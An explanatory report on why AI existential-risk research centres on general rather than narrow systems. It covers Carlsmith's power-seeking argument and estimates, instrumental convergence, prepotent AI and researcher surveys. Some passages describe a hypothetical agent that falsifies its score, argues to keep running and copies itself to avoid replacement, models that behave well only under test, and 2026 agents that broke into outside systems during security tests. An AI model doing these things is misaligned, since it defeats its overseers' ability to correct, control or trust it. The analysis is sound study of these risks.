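# Why AI risk research concentrates on general systems, and which catastrophe scenarios need only narrow AI

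## What narrow and general AI mean, and what counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, worldwide harm, up to human extinction. Much of the writing on it assumes a general system, meaning one that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Yet many of the scenarios do not seem to need such a system. A program that picks out targets for a drone does only one job, as does one that proposes toxic molecules or one that looks for missile launches in satellite data. This report explains why the research still concentrates on general systems.

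Researchers tend to justify the focus on general AI by arguing that a misaligned general system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, is the most direct route to extinction. Such a system could turn superhuman abilities against people without anyone having wanted it to. On this view, people who misuse narrow tools could do terrible damage, but that damage would lead to extinction less directly, and stopping them is more a matter of coordination between governments and companies than a technical problem. The argument may well be right, but it combines a claim about how bad the outcome would be with a claim about what kind of work would prevent it, and either could be true without the other. Testing it requires defining how much a system can do before it stops being narrow, and how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

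### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task or one domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human general systems, distinguishes narrow systems by their need for retraining before they can take on a new task.

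A narrow AI system can be highly capable. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, by Morris and colleagues, grades how well a system performs separately from how many things it can do. In the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo rank as "virtuoso" narrow systems, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chatbots of 2024 ranked three levels lower, at "emerging". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes their abilities as broad but inconsistent, roughly those of an unskilled person.

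General-purpose AI means existing models that perform many kinds of task. Large language models are the familiar example. They learn from huge amounts of text and can then translate, summarise, advise and write code. The term suits official reports and laws because people can apply it without deciding how a system compares with a human.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by comparison with humans. Here it means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses the term in a similar sense, for systems at least as intelligent as humans over a broad range of mental work. No definition is generally accepted. Among those that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects, one requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires performing every human cognitive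 skill better than the smartest people. Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level" because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are not general in the first place, and that a definition modelled on them therefore cannot describe anything general.

Companies also have a commercial stake in how AGI is defined. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI developer Anthropic, is among those who have suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. Scenarios about AGI therefore concern the present if the definition is loose, and the near or distant future if it is strict. Under either definition, a language model is still more general than a chess program.

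Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. A chess engine is superhuman without being superintelligent.

### Generality, agency and power

People often blur generality, agency, and power when they talk about "advanced" AI. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions toward a goal. A system with agency is called an agent, while tool AI answers or computes on request and pursues no goals of its own. Power is how much a system can change in the world, which depends partly on its skill and partly on what people connect it to.

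Ordinary examples show that a system's generality, its agency and its power to affect the world can vary separately. A chess engine used for analysis is a narrow tool that plays better than any human but cannot affect anything beyond the board. A guided missile that recognises its target by camera is just as narrow, but after launch it steers itself toward the target, and it carries a warhead. A chatbot that only returns text is general, but it waits for requests and affects the world only through what its readers do. A coding agent is both general and an agent. Given an instruction such as "find and fix this fault", it edits files, runs programs and checks the results on its own, and its power grows with the access its user grants.

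Kasirzadeh and Gabriel roughly quantify the same idea by rating four real systems from 0 to 5 for autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal effect on the surroundings), goal complexity and generality.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
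| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the highest ratings for autonomy and efficacy, and a lower rating for generality than a chatbot from 2022. Efficacy ratings depend heavily on a system's surroundings. A system with a small repertoire of actions rates 1 inside a simulation and 3 in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy scores as heuristics, and both language models in the table are old. They also treat generality as one ingredient of agency, whereas this report keeps the two separate. These caveats don't change the basic observation that a car can kill someone without being able to hold a conversation, which barely depends on the scores.

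Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nevertheless think that danger rises with generality in one respect, because highly specialised agents may cause serious trouble in their own field but are unlikely to produce effects across several sectors at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly holds that the systems hardest to control combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. Even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would, it argues, pose a negligible risk of escaping control, because its generality would be low.

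That is plausible as a statement about control, but it does not cover cases where a system stays perfectly under control and its owner uses it to kill people. Several of the scenarios that need only narrow AI are like this.

AI can also be powerful without any single system being general. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists abilities that would each be dangerous on their own: hacking into computers and copying itself onto them, doing science well enough to design a virus, and controlling automated weapons. This is partly why he writes about "advanced capabilities" rather than AGI. He also notes that automating a wide variety of tasks does not require one system that can do them all. A collection of specialized systems might be enough, though he grants that generality has its own benefits and that training methods may push developers toward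 it.

### Where narrow ends

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise "Levels of AGI" for offering only two settings, narrow and general. On their own scale, a level 1 system masters one task, such as a single game, and a level 2 system handles a family of related tasks, such as board games. Level 3 covers several domains that call on different abilities, level 4 covers most human cognitive domains, and level 5 covers all of them. The scale doesn't mark where narrow AI ends, though most people would put it around level 2 or 3.

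The boundary between narrow and general AI is unclear for biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genetic sequences. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Evo 2 works on genetic sequences. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose AI, in the same table as GPT-5, because users can adapt them to a variety of tasks. A model trained to predict protein structure can also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides (short ring-shaped chains of amino acids).

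The *Singapore Consensus* uses AlphaFold as its example of high intelligence in a narrow domain, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also lists protein structure prediction as a narrow capability. Different authorship doesn't fully explain why the International AI Safety Report classifies it differently, since Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and is also on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*. The version of AlphaFold explains a little more, because the *Singapore Consensus* cites the 2021 version and AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule. But the argument from adaptability applies to any model that predicts protein structure, including the 2021 version.

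Classifying AlphaFold 3 as general would, by definition, remove the misuse of biological design tools from the list of dangers posed by narrow AI, without changing what anyone could do with the software.

In this report, a system is narrow if it is confined to one domain, however many tasks it performs there. AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and self-driving cars are therefore narrow. A language model that a company has adapted for laboratory work is still general as long as it can do much else. Several narrow systems linked together also count as narrow, provided that each does only its own kind of task. Some cases will stay doubtful, because domains have no sharp edges and some, such as biology, are large. But the rule reflects whether a system could deal with an obstacle outside its own field, which matters in the argument over AGI.

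### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is serious worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord, whose account Kasirzadeh (2024) adopts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader definition includes the premature extinction of any intelligent life that originated on Earth. According to Kasirzadeh, the usual criteria for separating existential harms from lesser ones are how far the harm spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

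The distinction is more than a matter of degree, because a population can recover from enormous losses but not from extinction. In a world of about 8 billion people, an event that killed 10% would leave 800 million dead, more than any war has killed, and 7.2 billion alive. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its former size in about 11 years. If the event killed 99.99%, the 800,000 survivors would need roughly 930 years at the same rate, and that rate is optimistic for people living after such destruction.

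Human extinction also requires a different kind of cause from a disaster that kills one person in ten. Such a disaster would have to happen 217 times in a row, with no births in between, before the expected number of survivors fell below one. To kill everyone, something must reach people on remote islands, in submarines and in bunkers, which a weapon meant for cities or armies generally will not do. Much of the case for concentrating on AGI rests on this difference, because a hostile system with general ability could search for survivors.

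A global catastrophe that falls short of extinction is still existential if the survivors can never rebuild. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might also be existential, even if it killed relatively few people, so the death toll alone is not enough to classify a scenario.

A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe but cannot cause one alone. Bengio and colleagues give the example of poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious actors to obtain and misuse an AI system. The term helps clear up a common confusion, because writers use "risk", as Kasirzadeh notes, for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. When two people call a narrow system an existential risk, one may mean that it could end humanity by itself, and the other only that it raises the chance of a nuclear war.

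### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every scenario:

1. Could it happen with systems that each do one kind of task?
2. What gives the harm its scale?
3. What would prevent recovery?
4. What does AI add to a danger that already existed?

The last is close to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Counting only this added risk avoids attributing the whole danger of, say, nuclear weapons to AI.

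In a hypothetical accident, a company runs a million self-driving cars on the same software and one night sends them an update that makes them misjudge certain junctions. Narrow AI is enough to cause this, since the cars only drive. The harm is widespread because every car receives the same fault within hours. If one car in a hundred has a fatal crash before the company notices, and each crash kills one person, 10,000 people die. Society can recover, because the company can halt the fleet and restore the old software, and roads, hospitals and government still work. The deaths are a disaster for one or more countries but fall far short of a global catastrophe.

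It is harder to say what AI adds. Human drivers also misjudge junctions, but they do so separately, and a million of them do not develop the same bad habit overnight. A faulty brake part fitted to a million ordinary cars would also produce failures with a common cause, but the part would wear out at different times in different cars, giving engineers a chance to spot the pattern while most of the fleet is still safe.

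## The argument that a misaligned general system is the most direct route to extinction

The case for concentrating on AGI is about a system that, unlike a faulty car facing a recall, could foresee being switched off and try to prevent it, because it could not reach its goal once it was off. Several writers developed this argument over about half a century, beginning with one who hoped that such machines would save humanity.

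I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would probably begin before the end of the twentieth century. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

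Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (first released in 2021) sets out the concern as six premises and assigns a probability to each.

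Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will become able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that plan with an accurate picture of the world.
2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use them.
3. Such systems may speed up AI research itself, which would take their abilities well past the human level.
4. Giving them the goals their developers intend will be hard, and tests may not reveal the failures.
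5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a system with an unintended goal will tend to seek power and resist correction.
6. Some systems will do this after people have put them to use, and will succeed to the point where humanity permanently loses control.
7. That loss would be an existential catastrophe, and could well end in extinction.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on Good's premise about AI research. He thinks serious danger could arise even if progress is gradual and no single system pulls ahead of the rest, though faster progress would leave people less time to respond.

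### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Bostrom's list of these means, as Carlsmith sets it out, is staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. A system that manages investments and one that designs bridges both need to keep running to finish their work, and both would do it better with more computing power, whether or not they fear death or enjoy control.

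Carlsmith limits his claim about power-seeking to systems that are already misaligned in some respect. He argues that if such a system plans strategically toward a goal nobody intended, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

Carlsmith's main illustration is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, and gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. Both teams nevertheless learned to use the objects as resources. The hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks, and when the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room. The experiment is weak evidence about dangerous AI, since nobody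 was trying to discourage the players from grabbing things, and Carlsmith doubts how much they were planning. But it does show that instrumental convergence does not depend on generality. The players could only play hide-and-seek, so they could seize only blocks and ramps, while a system that understands money, computers and institutions has much more to seize.

One objection is that many intelligent people show no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances. Most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too small for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system that could gain power easily would be in the same position as the person crossing the street. Other critics attribute human ambition to evolution, which AI systems do not share. This doesn't refute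 the claim that power is useful, but it suggests a better objection. Developers can deliberately train systems not to seek power, and nothing comparable happened in human evolution.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a misaligned system would not seek power. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and has a flaw in its goals, so that during certain storms it sends power to town A but not town B. The system could plan cleverly for town A and still never consider hacking into more computers or preventing engineers from taking back the grid. It would do harm without threatening humanity. He doubts how stable such a system would be, because it would have to consistently pass over useful plans that it could recognise. Giving systems only short-term goals might also help, since many ways of gaining power take a long time to become useful. But people want systems that can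 run factories and companies for years, and developers may not be able to tell how far ahead a trained system is planning. Instrumental convergence is therefore a prediction about what training will produce, and it could turn out false for the systems people build.

### What generality contributes

Suppose a company uses an AI system to run its data centres, and training has given the system the goal of keeping one performance score high, whether or not customers are well served. The engineers notice and decide to replace it. If the system is a narrow scheduling program, it cannot resist, because it only assigns jobs to machines and its model of the world includes neither engineers nor the possibility of being replaced. Customers may lose service for a few hours while staff go back to the old software.

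Suppose instead that the system is a general agent, much more capable than the staff. It could falsify the score to make the fault seem fixed. If the engineers locked the records, it could write them a persuasive case for keeping it running, or rent computers elsewhere and run a copy of itself there. These obstacles are both technical and social, and a system limited to one domain would eventually meet one that it could not even represent. Generality matters most here because people usually contain a dangerous machine by blocking the few things it can do.

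It also matters for testing. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition of the danger is that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well only while it is being tested, a problem engineers do not face when they test a bridge.

The last contribution is to research. A system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher, from forming hypotheses to debugging code, could help build its successor, which is Good's loop. A program that does only one part of the job would speed up that part, but people would still limit the pace of the rest. Bostrom, whose figures Carlsmith repeats, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. That doesn't mean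 a computer would think ten million times faster, and Carlsmith warns that self-improvement loops can peter out. Still, people can copy software that does research well, which they can't do with a good human researcher.

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or resist cleanup. A system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as the power people have already given it allows, so he finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain that harm before it became existential. This is the best reason for treating narrow failures as less dangerous, but it holds only if people have time to respond. If a narrow system contributes to a nuclear launch, the harm that follows does not depend on the system adapting.

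His own conditions do not mention generality at all. The systems he worries about have:

- *advanced capability*, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion;
- *agentic planning*, meaning that they make and carry out plans toward objectives using a model of the world;
- *strategic awareness*, meaning that the model is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to.

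Carlsmith chose these conditions because they are weaker than AGI or superintelligence. AlphaGo satisfies the planning condition but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. He thinks self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness. A system could meet all three conditions with only one outstanding skill, and he expects such a system would be safer. An AI that excelled at one kind of medical research but was poor at hacking, persuasion and strategy might be as useful for curing cancer as a general one, and much less able to take over.

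A system built from specialised parts can also have all three properties. In Carlsmith's example, one program generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further programs. Together they pursue the company's long-term earnings, although no single program does. If linked narrow systems still count as narrow, narrow AI could in principle meet the argument's conditions.

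A narrow system would struggle to meet the condition of strategic awareness. Carlsmith's test is whether a system could predict, about as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted shutdown or gained more computing power. This requires some knowledge of computers, organisations and human behaviour, which a model trained only on protein sequences would have no way to learn. The argument therefore requires broad understanding, though not necessarily broad skill. Language models acquire such understanding as a by-product of training on huge amounts of internet text, and Carlsmith remarks that this method is badly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its own situation. In practice, the systems that come closest to meeting his conditions are general ones, although the definition leaves room for others.

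### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith asked how likely it was that all of this would happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, so multiplying his estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true. The last column below shows what the overall probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

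| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build systems with the three properties at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways with high impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
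| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The total is about 5%. The two premises that could raise it most are that alignment proves this difficult and that the damage grows into a permanent loss of control. Doubling the probability of the first to 80% would double the total to 10.3%, and lowering that probability to 10% would reduce the total to 1.3%. Near-certainty that people will build such systems, the subject of much of the public argument about AGI, would raise the total only to 8%.

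Carlsmith had little confidence in the figure. His low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. He also warned that nearly everyone he talked to about the subject shared his concern. At the time he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk, and in 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

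Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, reviewed the argument in 2023 and put the total probability at about 1%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the early premises, giving 80%, 90% and 58%, but much more optimistic about the later stages, giving only a 5% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with that figure alone lowers his total to 0.6%. The disagreement is mostly about whether people would stop a misaligned system in time. Skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to questions about 2070, but Carlsmith had no track record on such questions either.

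Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make the estimate too low, because people hesitate to put any premise near 100% and because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his figures consistent between versions, so the agreement is not independent support for the estimate.

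### From losing control to extinction

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability of existential catastrophe, which could happen without anyone dying. Humanity could permanently lose control and still survive, as chimpanzees survive in a world that people run. His argument therefore needs another step to show that humanity would go extinct.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that an AI technology could kill everyone without being aimed at people if it kept changing the Earth on a global scale and nobody could stop it. People can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, and they need oxygen, clean water and digestible food. Pushing just one of these conditions out of range would be enough to kill them. Machines can work in conditions that people can't survive, as they do on the sea floor, in space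 and on Mars. Critch and Krueger compare an AI of this kind, picked at random, to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable.

The comparison is loose, because nobody picks AI systems at random. Developers shape them, and early ones would depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. Critch and Krueger accept the general point, and leave open how much care would be enough to keep the Earth habitable. But their argument explains why people describe misaligned AGI as the most *direct* route. A pandemic or a nuclear war eventually subsides, but a system that had taken control would still be there, changing the planet. This doesn't show that misaligned AGI is also the most *likely* route.

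### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger also make the best-developed case that the danger begins well below AGI. They call an AI technology prepotent if it meets two conditions. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they wanted to. The definition doesn't require human-level ability or even an agent with goals, and many interacting systems could be prepotent together.

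They name three abilities that might each be enough. *Technological autonomy* is the ability to outdo the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. *Replication speed* is the ability to copy itself and consume physical resources faster than civilisation can react. *Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. To show that a single ability can be decisive, they describe a virus that destroys a large animal. The virus only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system, and it can do so without being more intelligent than its host in any sense.

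This is a good argument against starting from superintelligence, as Bostrom did, but it does less to show that narrow AI could end humanity. A system that outperforms all the world's scientists and engineers combined is not narrow in any ordinary sense, and manipulating whole nations takes knowledge of politics, history and individual people. Replication is the best candidate for a single dangerous skill, but a virus needs only that skill because its host's cells do the rest of the work. A machine copying itself in the physical world would need metals, energy and factories. Producing these or taking them from their owners would require most of the abilities the example was meant to do without. Critch and Krueger themselves judged in 2020 that AI was too limited in ability and range of uses to threaten humanity's existence.

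The line between AGI and narrow AI is probably the wrong one for judging this danger, because a system could fall short of AGI on many tests and still be prepotent.

### Whether AGI is an empty idea

*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) goes further and calls AGI an empty construct. The criticism has some merit, because a threshold that nobody can identify is a poor basis for law.

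The premises above mostly survive the objection, because none of them uses the term "AGI". Carlsmith is scornful of the term, and notes that people sometimes use it to mean nothing more than "the big AI thing". Without it, we can still ask whether a system hacks better than the best human hackers, or whether it makes plans to avoid being shut down. The objection is a bigger problem for forecasts of the year AGI will arrive. But the ideas Carlsmith uses instead, such as "agentic planning", are also vague. He lists this vagueness among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead, because a writer can show that a system plans in a weak sense and then predict its behaviour as if it planned in a strong one.

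A related objection is that AI ability will stay uneven, with systems brilliant at some things and unreliable at others. One reply is that a system could seize power without being good at everything. If it could not handle physical work, it might pay or persuade people to do it. But a long campaign against human opposition can fail at many points. Carlsmith's list of what it might involve includes staying hidden, getting money and computing power, controlling infrastructure and developing new technology. He points out that some of these require laboratories, or chip factories costing billions of dollars, which are hard to conceal. A serious weakness in any area the plan depended on would give people a chance to stop it. Unevenness therefore lowers the chance of a complete loss of control more than it lowers the chance of serious damage along the way, unless the system can find people or other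 programs to make up for its weaknesses.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Carlsmith expected misaligned power-seeking to appear first in systems too weak to get away with it. He called such cases warning shots, and his examples were breaking out of a contained environment and gaining unauthorised access to resources.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed similar cases, in which general-purpose agents undergoing security tests broke into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. The incidents show that such agents can cross a boundary set by their developers and affect real organisations, and that developers do not always notice at once. They also fit the idea that an agent will acquire whatever access helps with its task.

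These cases are weaker evidence of a drive for power. The tests measured skill at breaking into computers, so the agents did something close to what they had been told to do, but against the wrong targets. Anthropic attributed its cases to misconfigured tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That is very different from seeking lasting control over people. The damage was also far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise. Both companies suspended some training or testing afterwards, which is the kind of correction the superforecasters expected.

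How reassuring the correction is depends on what developers fixed. In Carlsmith's example, penalising a system for lying may teach it not to lie, or only to avoid lies that people would detect. He also expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which actions people will catch. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that the problem is solved or that the systems have become more careful about getting caught. Recognising a problem also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem.

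### Reasons for giving the problem priority

The argument so far does not imply that researchers should work on misaligned AGI before other dangers. Even if a disaster would be terrible, working to prevent it may be a poor use of another researcher's time if many people are already doing so or if research would not help. People who favour the focus on AGI therefore add other reasons.

The first problem is that nobody knows how to make a general system safe. Making a technology safe takes work beyond making it function. It was easier to build an aeroplane that could fly than one that flew reliably in bad weather. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by understanding each component and partly by learning from crashes. Carlsmith doubts that either method will carry over easily to AI. Developers can train a model to perform a task, and then train a larger one, without understanding how either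 works. Learning from failures works badly if systems hide their goals, and it does not work at all if a failure is permanent.

The contrast with misuse is less clear than it seems, because the coordination needed to prevent misuse is also an unsolved problem. Governments have failed for decades to coordinate on climate change. At most, the contrast shows that a computer scientist can contribute more to alignment than to a treaty, which is weak evidence about which of the two the world needs more.

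Neglect is another reason. In 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They blamed this partly on a culture in computer science of describing the benefits of one's work but not the harms, and partly on the subject's origins in science fiction, which put academics off. In a field that small, one more researcher can make a large difference, but the advantage shrinks as others join.

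A solution might also help with other dangers. Critch and Krueger suggest that safe and powerful AI could automate a wide range of measures for preventing them. They also caution that a safety technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones would give people false confidence. This reason also has a gap, because an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants would help a terrorist start an epidemic as well as help a public health agency stop one.

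Critch and Krueger responded by widening the problem to include settings with several people, several AI systems or both. Of the 29 research directions they examine, 17 concern these settings, where each system may obey its own user and the systems may still together produce a result nobody wants. Critch thinks research should concentrate on settings with many people and many systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better if researchers could just get one system to do what one person intends. That would remove the danger his report describes, but it would not stop a person from using the system to carry out a massacre.

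## How much of the research is about general systems, and what researchers expect

Critch and Carlsmith disagree about which problem to work on first. To learn how much the rest of the field disagreed, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. Most of the 135 worked at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. The answers predate ChatGPT, but they show how specialists divided the risk among different scenarios at the time.

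Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then estimate how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

- *Superintelligence*: a single system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- *Influence-seeking systems*: people accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control once those systems are capable enough.
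- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- *War*: people fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI.
- *Misuse*: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.
- *Other scenarios*.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians add up to at most 82.5% because medians need not total 100%, even when each person's answers do. For example, if three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and their answers are 70, 20 and 10, then 10, 70 and 20, then 20, 10 and 70, the median for each scenario is 20% and the medians total 60%. The survey answers were lopsided in the same way. Every scenario had at least one respondent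 who gave it 70% or more, and the averages were higher than the medians, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

For the same reason, adding medians gives the wrong total for the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control. The organisers instead added each person's answers for those three, and the median total was 50%. If people's answers summed to 100%, the middle respondent put as much probability on war, misuse and "other" together as on misaligned AI. Some people's answers may not have summed to that, because the organisers asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

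The result suggests that people's writing concentrated on general systems more than their expectations did. The organisers pointed out that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents considered it about equally likely. Some 69% had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since their first year in the field, perhaps because they had come to take other scenarios more seriously. Respondents were also very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random.

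The survey's organisers admitted that it had flaws. They had defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a safe AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The organisers meant to include such cases but accepted that respondents may not have understood this. They also acknowledged that the scenarios might overlap, and regretted naming one of them after *Superintelligence*, since Bostrom's book describes many scenarios. Nor did they ask whether the systems involved would be narrow or general, though people could fight a war with either.

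### Later surveys

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. Their opinions formed two clusters, one seeing future AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off and the other as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. This split suggests that expectations about agency explain much of the disagreement. Most respondents had little exposure to the argument for focusing on misaligned AGI, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey did not ask respondents to divide the risk among scenarios.

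In a much larger survey in 2023, AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Respondents were asked only for an overall figure, so their answers can't update the 2020 survey's breakdown by cause.

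Kauk asked 241 language models the same question and also made them choose the most likely cause from four options. They chose rogue AI in 88% of answers, competition between companies or countries in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

These answers come from models, not experts, and Kauk thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, and the choices developers made in aligning them. They may be better evidence of what people have written about AI risk than of the risk itself. Forcing a single choice also hides the possibilities a respondent considers less likely. Someone who put 50% on misaligned systems and 12% on war would name misaligned systems every time, and so would someone who was certain of it. The 88% is therefore compatible with a belief that much of the danger comes from other sources.

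### What the papers are about

"AI safety" refers to two fields of very different size. The field whose researchers answered the 2020 survey grew out of concern about existential risk, and by a rough estimate about 1,100 people worked in it full-time in 2025. The other includes engineers who want a medical classifier to work on blurred images or a robot to avoid collisions, and many of them have no particular opinion about AGI.

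In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the larger field. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They then read titles, abstracts and finally full texts, and kept 383.

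Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the work on systems that modify their own code or resist correction, and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety and is not mainly a project about extinction.

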